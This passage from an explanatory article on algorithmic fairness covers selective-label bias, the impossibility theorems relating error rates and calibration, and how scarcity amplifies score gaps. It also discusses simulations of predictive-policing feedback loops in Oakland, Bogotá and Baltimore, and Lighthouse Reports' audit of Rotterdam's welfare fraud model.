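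Researchers narrow such ranges by making assumptions about the missing outcomes. One method is to train a second model to predict them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) presents this as an alternative to the naive approach of measuring disparities only among people an institution has accepted. But the second model may lack the same information as the first. In North, its training data would include only muddled claims, and without a field recording muddle, it would predict that 30 per cent of the tidy claims were faulty too.

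*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) states conditions under which an agency can recover a score's true performance by weighting the cases whose outcomes officials observed. Among people with the same recorded traits, whether officials observed the outcome must be unrelated to what the outcome was. Every kind of case must also have had some chance of being observed. The agency can then weight each observed case by the inverse of that chance. For example, if caseworkers check one in five claims of a certain kind, each checked claim counts as five.

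Weighting would work in South if the records had a field for muddle. Each muddled claim would count once and each checked tidy claim twice, which gives 600 + 2 × 200 = 1,000 faults in 10,000 claims. Weighting would fail in North because caseworkers there checked no tidy claims, so there are none to weight.

Liu and colleagues also have a result for agencies that can't justify those conditions. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, the available data may be enough to show that a current rule is inefficient. Liu and colleagues can then construct another rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They have not yet published applications to real data.

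Random checks satisfy the conditions by design, because the agency knows every claim's chance of selection. Suppose the agency draws 400 claims at random from each district. It should find about 40 faults in each sample, a rate of 10 per cent with a margin of error of about three percentage points. That is precise enough to reject the model with fault rates of 30 per cent in North and 13 per cent in South. Measuring each rate to within one point would take about 3,500 checks per district, but the smaller city office can do only 2,000 a year. Random checks also don't remove label bias if caseworkers still search some files more thoroughly than others.

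A court can hardly release defendants at random to improve its data, but Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that human decisions already contain a good deal of randomness that researchers can use. For instance, if chance determines whether a strict or a lenient judge hears a case, the people whom lenient judges release provide some evidence about similar people whom strict judges detain.

### Why error rates and reliability conflict

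Even with perfect records, groups may have different base rates, and then some measures of fairness conflict. The simplest version of the conflict uses four quantities, calculated separately for each group: the base rate (p), the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV). PPV is the share of flags that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate.

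In a group of N people, N × p have the outcome, and the model correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two expressions gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives the identity that Chouldechova published in 2017:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows two groups of 3,000 claimants. In both, 60 per cent of flags are correct and the model misses 30 per cent of faulty claims.

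| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 40% |
| Faulty claims | 600 | 1,200 |
| Correct flags | 420 | 840 |
| Wrong flags | 280 | 560 |
| Correct claims | 2,400 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 11.7% | 31.1% |

Group B has twice as many wrong flags as group A and fewer blameless people, so a blameless person in group B is more likely to be flagged. Chouldechova also shows how this affects punishment. If every flag stops a household's payments for 30 days, blameless households lose an average of 3.5 days of payments in group A and 9.3 in group B. Her work grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a court risk score, in which critics compared error rates and the developer compared predictive values.

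In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar theorem for scores without a cutoff. It concerns three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and so do people without the outcome. A score can meet all three only if the two groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

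To see why, let x be the average score of people in a group without the outcome and y the average score of those with it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = (1 − p)x + py, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score can meet all three conditions, but that is useless for choosing whom to check.

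Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies to human judgement as well as algorithms, so replacing a model with caseworkers who estimate probabilities would not remove the constraint.

Biased records can create this conflict even when it is avoidable. North and South have the same true base rate, so a score could in principle have equal error rates and equal predictive value in both. Suppose a score does, with a true PPV of 60 per cent in each district, and the agency tests it on the first set of records, in which caseworkers picked files at random. Only a fifth of the faulty claims in North are recorded as faulty, so the measured PPV is 12 per cent there, compared with 36 per cent in South. An auditor who trusted the records would conclude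 that flags were three times as reliable in South as in North, and might recommend flagging more people in South.

### How much room the theorems leave

Under these theorems, an agency can still narrow one gap without widening another. If the agency gathers better information and raises the PPV to 90 per cent and cuts the FNR to 10 per cent in both groups, the false positive rates fall to 2.5 per cent in group A and 6.7 per cent in group B. The gap between them shrinks from 19 percentage points to 4, while PPV and FNR stay equal across the groups. Blameless people in group B still face about 2.7 times the risk of a false positive as those in group A, because that ratio depends only on the base rates when PPV and FNR are equal.

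Without better information, the agency must choose which inequality to accept. It could bring group B's false positive rate down to 11.7 per cent while keeping the PPV at 60 per cent, but it would then miss 74 per cent of that group's faulty claims. Or it could equalise both error rates and accept that flags are right 80 per cent of the time in group B and 60 per cent in group A. Chouldechova prefers to let PPV differ between groups in at least some cases. She found in court data that a difference of even a few points allows a wide range of error rates.

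Many real scores probably also have avoidable flaws that an agency can correct without any trade-off. Liu and colleagues designed their method to detect such cases.

### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

Corbett-Davies and Goel object that error rates often measure the wrong thing. They propose that an agency estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone, set by weighing the benefits of acting against the harms. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, for example, a court should detain defendants whose risk is at least 50 per cent. Fairness then depends on whether people at the threshold face the same standard. Error rates also depend on people far above or below the threshold, so they vary with the mix of risks in each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

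*A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) uses an example from the philosopher David Gray Grant to illustrate the problem. Professional thieves have a 90 per cent chance of reoffending and amateurs a 10 per cent chance, and a model correctly flags only the professionals as high-risk. One group contains 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and the other contains 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. The false positive rate is 53 per cent in the first group and 1 per cent in the second, although the model treats every professional alike and every amateur alike.

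Equalising false positive rates across racial groups can do harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel used data from a Florida county and assumed that courts should detain defendants with at least a 25 per cent risk of violent reoffending. Equalising the rates would require a threshold of 17 per cent for one racial group and 31 per cent for the other, so the court would detain some people while releasing others who posed a greater risk. Discarding information about black defendants could also equalise the rates, but it would make predictions for them barely better than chance. Baumann also found cases where constraints meant to increase fairness left some subgroups significantly worse off.

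A fall in a group's false positive rate may not mean that the group is better off. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who begin to pursue minor drug offences that mostly involve black people. The newly arrested defendants are low-risk, and courts release them before trial. The false positive rate for black defendants falls because its denominator now includes more people who do not reoffend, although the policy has arguably hurt the black community.

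In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) also argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. He notes that in criminal justice, base rates differ far more between men and women than between any racial groups, so anyone who insists on equal false positive rates across races has to explain how to treat differences between the sexes.

These objections are persuasive when the scores reflect true risk. With biased labels, a single threshold applies different standards to different groups. If the agency investigates every claim whose recorded risk is at least 5 per cent, the true risk at the threshold is 25 per cent in North and about 8 per cent in South. Corbett-Davies and Goel want to prevent this kind of unequal treatment at the margin. An agency needs independent evidence that its labels are about equally accurate for each group before it uses their argument to dismiss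 a gap in error rates.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further and argues that most statistical criteria are not necessary for fairness, even when base rates are equal. In his example, everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and then enters one of two rooms at random. An algorithm uses the number on each label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

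Suppose an algorithm reads the chance of heads labelled on each person's coin and predicts heads when it is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads in exactly these proportions, each room has 10 heads. The false positive rate is then 3 in 10 in room A and 4 in 10 in room B, and the false negative rate is 1 in 10 in room A and 4 in 10 in room B. The algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden examines, all except calibration, even though it ignores the rooms and nobody could predict the coins better. Hedden accepts that a violation may still be evidence of unfairness, and that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression.

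Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that a coin's label describes only that coin, whereas a reoffending score describes a person based on other people's behaviour. They argue that this conflicts with a right to be treated as an individual, and that equal error rates may therefore be necessary for such scores to be fair. This difference limits what the coin example can show. But Hedden also considers people who are assigned to rooms at random, with a calibrated algorithm predicting whether they will default on loans or reoffend. Error rates could also differ between these rooms, and it is hard to see how the algorithm would be unfair to anyone because of their room.

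Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that everyone belongs to many groups, in reply to defenders of calibration who often say that it makes a score mean the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. Suppose 30 per cent of claimants with a score of 0.3 have faulty claims in both North and South, but the figure is 45 per cent for the half who are self-employed and 15 per cent for the rest. The score is calibrated by district but badly miscalibrated by type of work, and the mathematics does not determine which grouping gives an individual's score its meaning.

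Calibration can also conceal deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by postcode alone, ignoring their incomes and credit histories. If black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in areas with high default rates. Loi and Heitz (2022) conclude in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that violating calibration is unfair only in some settings.

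Philosophers disagree, and Hu counts Grant among those who still defend equal error rates. In practice, a gap in error rates gives an agency good reason to investigate, but the agency can't tell from the gap alone whether the cause is a biased label, poor information about one group or a real difference in risk.

### Scarcity magnifies gaps

As in the invented office, a modest gap in scores between groups can become a large gap in treatment when an agency can handle only the people with the highest scores. How large depends on the cutoff. In the table, scores in both groups follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread, and the averages are half a standard deviation apart. Cutoffs are given in standard deviations above the lower group's average.

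| Cutoff | Higher group selected | Lower group selected | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.1% | 50.0% | 1.4 | 19.1 |
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 1.9 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 4.6 | 0.5 |

The ratio grows because a normal curve falls ever more steeply in its tail, and the lower group is always further out. The difference in percentage points shrinks over the same range, so two analysts could look at this table and disagree about whether scarcity increases or reduces the inequality.

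Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, add the accuracy of the score to this picture. In their August 2026 paper, t is the cutoff, Δ is the gap between the groups' average true risks, and ρ is the correlation between score and true risk, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect ranking. Far out in the tail, the ratio of selection rates D grows in proportion to an exponential:

D ∝ exp(t × ρ × Δ)

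Scarcity and accuracy therefore multiply each other's effect. In the example above, with a cutoff of 2, halving ρ from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the ratio from 2.9 to about 1.8, because a noisier ranking gives the lower group more places by accident. Moon and colleagues conclude that removing bias from a score doesn't solve the problem, since scarcity will magnify whatever gap remains.

The researchers tested the idea on records from the Children's Aid Society of Toronto, which held 37,201 case notes on 583 families from 2022 to 2025. A language model classified each note by whether it documented progress towards the family's goals. A family's risk score was the share of its notes that did not document progress. The average score was 0.443 for the 178 families served by Inner Toronto teams and 0.385 for the 405 served by Outer Toronto teams. The researchers then simulated giving priority to the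 families with the highest scores.

| Share of all families selected | Inner Toronto | Outer Toronto | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 49.7% | 42.9% | 1.2 |
| 25% | 32.6% | 21.5% | 1.5 |
| 15% | 20.1% | 12.6% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 9.1% | 3.2% | 2.8 |

The pattern fits the theory, but the last row depends on few families, about 16 from Inner and 13 from Outer Toronto. If three of those 16 places had gone to Outer families, the ratio would have been about 1.8. Moon and colleagues varied accuracy only by adding random noise to the finished scores, and this noise may not resemble the errors of a real, less accurate model.

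The label may also be a poor measure of progress. A note that records no progress could mean that a family is in trouble, but it could also mean that the services it needs have a waiting list or that its caseworker writes brief notes. If waiting lists or note-writing habits differ between Inner and Outer teams, part of the gap is label bias. In earlier work, people had checked the language model's judgements against 6,031 notes, which could show whether the model read the notes correctly but not whether the notes reflected the families' real progress.

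A model that predicted deaths from breast cancer among about 135,000 US patients showed a similar pattern. When the researchers selected the patients with the top 5 per cent of risk scores, they chose 8.8 per cent of Black patients and 4.5 per cent of white patients. If selection brought faster treatment, this disparity would favour Black patients, who had the higher death rate. Whether a growing ratio is unjust therefore depends on whether selection helps or harms people, and on whether the gap in scores reflects a real difference in need.

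Moon and colleagues argue that the ratio is the better measure because, when places are scarce, differences in percentage points are small however an agency distributes the places. The ratio shows how unequal people's chances are. The difference in percentage points is more useful for estimating how many people a policy change would affect, so an agency should publish both.

They propose increasing the supply of places or deliberately making the ranking coarser. An agency could put all cases above a certain score into one band and choose among them by lottery. It would then pass over some of the highest-scoring families in favour of others with slightly lower scores. That is a serious drawback if the scores are accurate, but a much smaller one if fine differences between them are mostly noise. A lottery would also let the agency fairly compare similar families who did and did not get help,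 which it can't do when it works strictly down a list.

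## Simulations of predictive policing and its effect on crime data

In the example of North and South, caseworkers checked one district three times as often as the other, and the model learned the difference. When a police force uses a model to plan patrols, a feedback loop can create such an imbalance, since officers record some crimes only because the model sent them there. The loop is hard to observe in a real city because nobody knows how much crime goes unrecorded, so researchers have relied heavily on simulations in which they set or estimate the true crime rates.

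### The PredPol formula

Place-based predictive policing forecasts where crime will occur, not who will commit it. The best-known commercial system, PredPol, grew out of a collaboration around 2010 between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*. Its developers borrowed a model of earthquake aftershocks. Like an earthquake, a crime can make another more likely nearby for a while, because burglars often return to the same area and gangs retaliate.

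Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, divided police areas into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and calculated a rate of crime for each:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θ × ω × e^(−ω(t − tₙᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the predicted rate of crime in box n at time t. The background rate, μₙ, reflects how much crime the police recorded in that box over the past 365 days. Each tₙᵢ is the time of an earlier recorded crime in the box, and Σ adds up the effects of these crimes. Each crime triggers an average of θ further crimes, the effect fades at rate ω, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

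For example, suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which doubles the predicted rate to 0.04. The extra risk halves about every seven days, so the rate is 0.03 after a week and almost back to 0.02 after a month.

In Los Angeles the program ran at four each morning and marked the 20 highest-ranked boxes in each police division on a map. The formula has no terms for race, income or patrols, and Mohler and colleagues note that it doesn't account for police interrupting a chain of crimes. It counts a burglary the same whether a resident reported it or a passing officer discovered it. If extra patrols lead to more recorded crimes in a box, its predicted rate therefore rises, even if the amount of crime there has not changed.

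### One officer and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled predictive policing with two areas and one officer. An urn holds a red ball for every crime on record in area A and a black ball for every crime on record in area B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The area with more records therefore tends to get more patrols, and only the patrolled area can gain records. The model generously assumes that the officer discovers crime at its true rate and records it honestly.

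Suppose a patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either area. One might expect patrols to settle at half and half, but the long-run share that goes to A is a random draw from a beta distribution, which depends only on the starting records. If the urn starts with r red and b black balls, the probability of ending at a share x is proportional to

x^(r − 1) × (1 − x)^(b − 1)

If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of patrols is equally likely. With six red and four black, A's long-run share averages 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. With 60 red and 40 black, the average is the same, but the standard deviation falls to 5 points and A ends up with less than half the patrols in about 2 per cent of cases. More historical data therefore keeps patrols closer to the old pattern. On average, the loop doesn't enlarge the initial imbalance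 here, but it doesn't correct it either, because the balls added reflect crimes found and not the number of patrols it took to find them.

The result changes if the two areas' crime rates differ even slightly. If patrols have a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11 per cent chance in area B, all patrols eventually go to B, whatever the starting records. If patrols were allocated in proportion to crime, A would get 48 per cent of them.

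The model can take a very long time to approach its limit, however. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, the model's typical path takes nearly 370 years of daily patrols to bring A's share down to 40 per cent. The theorem gives the direction of the feedback's effect, but a police force would replace its software many times before getting near the limit. The process is faster if the areas differ more, if officers find several crimes a day or if old records drop out of the data.

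Ensign and colleagues also ran a version with those features, using estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. The two areas with the most police records started with 609 and 379 balls, and their true crime rates were 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged towards sending the officer only to the first area, although that area had only 56.7 per cent of the two areas' crime.

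### Residents' reports and a correction

Police also learn about crime from residents, who can call from an area no officer is patrolling. Ensign and colleagues added these reports to the urn and weighted them relative to the crimes officers discover. The table applies their formula to a few cases, assuming that residents in both areas report crime at its true rate.

| Chance of finding a crime in A and B | Weight of residents' reports | A's share of crime | A's long-run share of patrols |
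|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | None | 47.6% | 0% |
| 10% and 11% | One tenth | 47.6% | 37.6% |
| 10% and 11% | Half | 47.6% | 46.4% |
| 10% and 30% | Half | 25.0% | 17.7% |

Even a small weight on residents' reports prevents the total collapse of patrols in A. With equal weights and similar crime rates, the remaining error is little more than one percentage point. The error is larger when the areas' crime rates differ more, which is when a forecast would be most useful, as Ensign and colleagues point out.

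They correct for this by discarding some of the crimes officers discover, with a larger share discarded from the places officers visit most. Suppose two areas have equal crime rates and an officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B. With a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime each day, the officer finds about 90 in A and about 10 in B. If the force discards each crime found in A with a probability of 90 per cent and each found in B with a probability of 10 per cent, about nine remain from each area. Weighting checked claims by the inverse of their chance of selection uses the same idea. Residents' reports don't depend on patrols, so the method keeps them all.

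With this filter, the urn settles at the true ratio of crime. Ensign and colleagues also tested the filter on PredPol's formula in 300 simulated runs of a year each. Without the filter, the split of patrols between two Oakland areas fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not settle at the true ratio. Including a large number of residents' reports did not fix this. With the filter, the split stayed around the true ratio, though with a lot of noise.

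The correction works only if every area has some chance of being patrolled. The simulated officer chooses an area at random, in proportion to predicted crime, but the Los Angeles software listed the top 20 boxes, and a box that never makes the list produces no discovered crimes to adjust. The method also assumes that a patrol is equally likely to notice a given crime in any area. If officers search people more readily in area A, the correction will preserve that difference, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might then fail.

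### Drug crime in Oakland

Ensign and colleagues took their Oakland data from Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which tested PredPol's published formula on the city's drug-crime records. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because information about it is also available from a source other than the police. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland by combining a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's demographic make-up.

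Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, whose residents are largely non-white and poor, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. When Lum and Isaac ran the formula for every day of 2011, it mostly flagged places already over-represented in police records. If police had followed it, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were about equal.

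Up to this point the simulation contained no feedback. Lum and Isaac then increased recorded crime by 20 per cent wherever the formula sent police, and fed those records back into the formula. It predicted that crime would be increasingly concentrated in the targeted places.

Critics objected that PredPol used crime reports instead of arrests, that it did not forecast drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, a human rights data group. The records included drug incidents that led to no arrest, and about 65 per cent of incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. She also argued that the feedback result would hold even if the estimates of drug use were wrong.

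These replies are only partly convincing. Police are presumably more likely to notice drugs on a street corner than in a living room, so some of the 200-fold gap may reflect where people use and sell drugs in public. The feedback result doesn't depend on the survey, but it depends on the extra 20 per cent, which Lum and Isaac assumed and did not measure. Drug crime is also an especially unfavourable case for the formula, because it rarely has a victim who calls the police. The simulation shows how badly the formula can do with such records, but not how PredPol performed on burglaries. Lum and Isaac also didn't compare the formula with the patrols that Oakland's police would have planned without it. They acknowledge that human analysts often used the same data, in many cases with discriminatory results.

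### Victims' reports in Bogotá

PredPol's makers said they left out arrests and drug offences. The developers of a competing product, HunchLab, said their crime data came from victims. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) examined whether these choices of data remove the bias.

The simulation used a survey by Bogotá's chamber of commerce, which asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they reported it. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims (p, in the notation used for benefit claims) ranged from 5 to 18 per cent across districts, and the share of victims who went to the police (q) ranged from 13 to 33 per cent. In the district of Usaquén, p was 18 per cent and q was 13 per cent, so about 2.3 per cent of residents had been victims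 and reported it. In Kennedy, p was 13 per cent and q was 28 per cent, which gives about 3.6 per cent. Kennedy therefore has the higher rate of victims in the records, although a larger share of residents had been victims in Usaquén.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime to match these figures and deleted the unreported crimes. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest, and each day it selected 50 hot spots from a grid of one-kilometre squares. Usaquén received 20.4 per cent of the hot spots it should have had, while Kennedy received 126.1 per cent. The amount of crime a square needed to be selected also differed between districts. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 per cent of victims reported crimes, the selected square with the least true crime had on average 2.7 times as much as its counterpart in Kennedy. A simple moving average of past crime counts produced similar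 disparities, so PredPol's particular formula was not the cause.

Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate, an obvious correction, gave most districts roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. All squares in a district receive the same adjustment, although unreported crime may be concentrated in a few of them. A full correction would need a separate survey for every square. Surveys also usually ask people where they live, not where the crime took place.

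The bias in Bogotá did not simply follow poverty. Usaquén, which lost the most patrols, is one of the city's richest districts, though it also contains poor neighbourhoods. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, had a below-average reporting rate of 17 per cent. Districts that gained patrols were middle-class or working-class. Akpinar and colleagues had no data on race, but they cite American research in which assaults with a Black victim and a Black offender had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing, at 44 per cent. They also cite research in which calls from Black neighbourhoods in Milwaukee fell after news of police violence. An analyst can't safely assume which groups unequal reporting will affect, or in which direction.

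Patrols in this simulation affect neither crime nor the records, so there is no feedback loop and the simulation isolates label bias in the reports. Ensign and colleagues assumed that residents report crime at its true rate, but Bogotá's survey suggests that this assumption can be far from true. Residents' reports can therefore prevent runaway feedback in the urn model even when the model still produces the wrong result.

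Without a survey, police records can't show whether an area is safe or its residents have stopped reporting crime. In *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026), Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues analysed more than 1.8 million crime records from Mexico City and identified areas whose reporting patterns differed from those of otherwise similar areas. They present these areas as places to investigate, not as proof of under-reporting.

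Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, trained a crime prediction model for four US cities that infers crime reporting rates from census data such as poverty and unemployment. Its predictions were fairer but less accurate. The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because researchers can check such predictions only against recorded crime, and a model that correctly allowed for unreported crime would fit those records less well.

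### PredPol against ordinary hot-spot maps in Baltimore

Police forces sent patrols to places with many recorded crimes long before PredPol existed. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) therefore compared PredPol's formula with two hot-spot maps, which spread each past crime over the area around it and add up the results. One map used a month of records and the other used a year or more.

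The simulation replayed 300 days of real crime records from Baltimore, starting on 1 January 2019. Each day a method assigned officers to neighbourhoods. Every officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting each crime there, so two officers together had a 75 per cent chance. The crimes they detected joined the data for the next day's assignment. Semsar and colleagues ran each method 20 times in each of eight settings, which combined 40 or 400 officers, the presence or absence of residents' reports, and either all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

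On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap in average police share between Black and white neighbourhoods in five settings, and the smallest gap in police relative to crime in six. The one-year map was usually the least fair by race. But PredPol's results worsened more often, as the next table shows.

| Measure that worsened during the 300 days | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
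|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 settings | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

PredPol also amplified bias faster on most measures. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six settings. A city that tested the software for a few months might therefore choose PredPol and later regret it, though Semsar and colleagues did not run the simulation long enough to test this. The eight settings also all use the same city and year, so a score of five out of eight is weak evidence of a general advantage.

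When PredPol used all crime records, it unexpectedly shifted patrols towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. When it used only aggravated assaults, it shifted them towards Black neighbourhoods. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. In some cases the racial gap narrowed only because patrols were moving towards the group that had started with fewer, so a gap might later have opened in the other direction.

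The most serious limitation is that Semsar and colleagues treat the crimes in Baltimore's database as all the crimes that happened. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but years of heavier policing have put twice as many crimes on record in one of them. Sending twice as many officers to that neighbourhood would then count as fair in the simulation. The simulation can measure the bias that a method adds to the records but not the bias already in them, which was the main concern in Oakland. It also assumes that every crime has the same 40 per cent chance of being reported, whereas reporting rates in Bogotá varied widely between districts. These flaws affect all three methods, so they weaken the comparison between PredPol and the maps less than they weaken any claim that either is fair.

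*Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing* (Barman and Barman, 2026) shows how much such results can change with the year and the number of officers. It used a different model to generate patrol locations in Baltimore and divided the detection rate for Black residents by the rate for white residents. The average ratio was 0.95 in 2017, 0.08 in 2018 and 15,714 in 2019, when the simulated detection rate for white residents was close to zero. In a separate test on the 2019 data, the ratio was 7.7 with 30 officers and 0.08 with 60, the number used in the main simulation. Ratios that vary this much are poor evidence of bias in either direction.

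### From a possible mechanism to a real city

The simulations show that the urn model can perpetuate an old imbalance even if the officer isn't prejudiced, and that unequal reporting can misdirect patrols even if the data contain no arrests. A formula can therefore be biased even if it uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. The simulations don't establish that a feedback loop operated in Oakland, Bogotá or Baltimore, because the researchers either built in the link between patrols and records or left it out.

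How much patrols affect crime records in practice depends partly on the type of crime. Wu and Frias-Martinez cite research in which victims or witnesses made about 80 per cent of crime reports and police at the scene about 6 per cent. If those shares hold for burglary, patrols can have only a modest direct effect on burglary records, and unequal reporting is probably the greater danger. The feedback loop could be much stronger for drug possession.

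Patrols may also prevent crime, but none of these simulations includes that effect. Prevention would reduce recorded crime in a patrolled area, which would weaken the feedback loop. Akpinar and colleagues point out that it could also cause a different mistake if the model responded to the lower numbers by moving officers away from a place where they were preventing crime.

To find out which effect prevails in a particular city, researchers would need logs of where officers went, crime records that show whether each report came from a resident or an officer, and a survey of victims by neighbourhood. Some researchers have studied real deployments with less data. The Markup (2021) analysed PredPol's predictions for US cities, and *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, compared arrests in a randomised trial in Los Angeles.

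## Inside welfare and child-protection models: audits of code and data

The researchers who simulated policing had to choose their own assumptions about patrols and records. Some investigators of welfare and child-protection scores have been able to examine the actual model an agency used, the records its developers trained it on, or the results of the checks it led to. They rarely get all three, and what they can conclude depends on which they have.

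| System | Model | Data on people | Recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, welfare fraud | Model file and code | Training inputs, released by accident | No |
| A Latin American country, child protection | List of variables, weights and performance | Yes, in confidence | Yes |
| France, family benefits | Code of the 2026 version | The agency's own study of high scorers | No |
| Sweden, parental benefit | No | Traits of people investigated in 2017 | Yes |
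| Denmark, pensions and child benefits | Redacted documents | No | No |
| Telangana, India, welfare records | No | No | No |

### Rotterdam's fraud score

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help decide which of its about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture helped build it. The model gave each person a score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Some only had to send in bank statements or proof of address. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to a benefit cut or a large repayment.

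Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, asked dozens of cities for material on such systems, but only Rotterdam handed over its model and source code. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each variable instead. The chart file turned out to contain the training data, without names or postcodes.

The version the city used in 2020 and 2021 had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, marital status, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' subjective assessments, some of them about physical appearance. It used gradient boosting, with 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each. Lighthouse's figures imply that the training data covered about 12,700 people whom the city had already investigated. The label recorded whether investigators had found a breach of the rules, without separating fraud from honest mistakes.

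### Changing one trait at a time

Lighthouse tested each input in two ways. The journalists first compared the scores of real groups in the training data, such as men and women. This shows how each group fares and is more relevant to indirect discrimination. They then made two copies of the data, changed only the input being tested (for example, making everyone male in one copy and female in the other), and scored both. This second test isolates the effect of the trait itself, so it is better evidence of direct discrimination. In both tests, "high risk" meant a score high enough to rank in the top tenth of the training data.

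The model flagged people who had not passed the Dutch-language requirement almost twice as often as people who had. When the journalists changed only that input, the ratio was still above 1.5, and when they changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, it was about 2.2. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination by origin to select people as high risk based on language.

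Parents appeared in the high-risk group at about 1.7 times their share of the data. But when the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the gap came from other inputs correlated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship, so removing the number of children from the model would have helped parents very little.

The pattern was reversed for sex. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but the difference grew to almost 0.02 when only sex was changed. Men had other traits that raised their scores, so comparing only the averages would underestimate the penalty for being a woman. With everything else equal, the model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men.

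The journalists also tested combinations of traits. When they made everyone in one copy of the data a migrant mother and everyone in another a single Dutch man, the model flagged the first copy more than five times as often. They built these profiles from traits they already knew raised or lowered the score, so the ratio shows how far apart the model could score people, not the typical gap between two groups in Rotterdam. Some of the altered records may describe unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a young child. Lighthouse repeated the tests on synthetic data and got mostly similar results, although on that data the model flagged men slightly more often than women when other traits were not held equal.

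### The records behind the score

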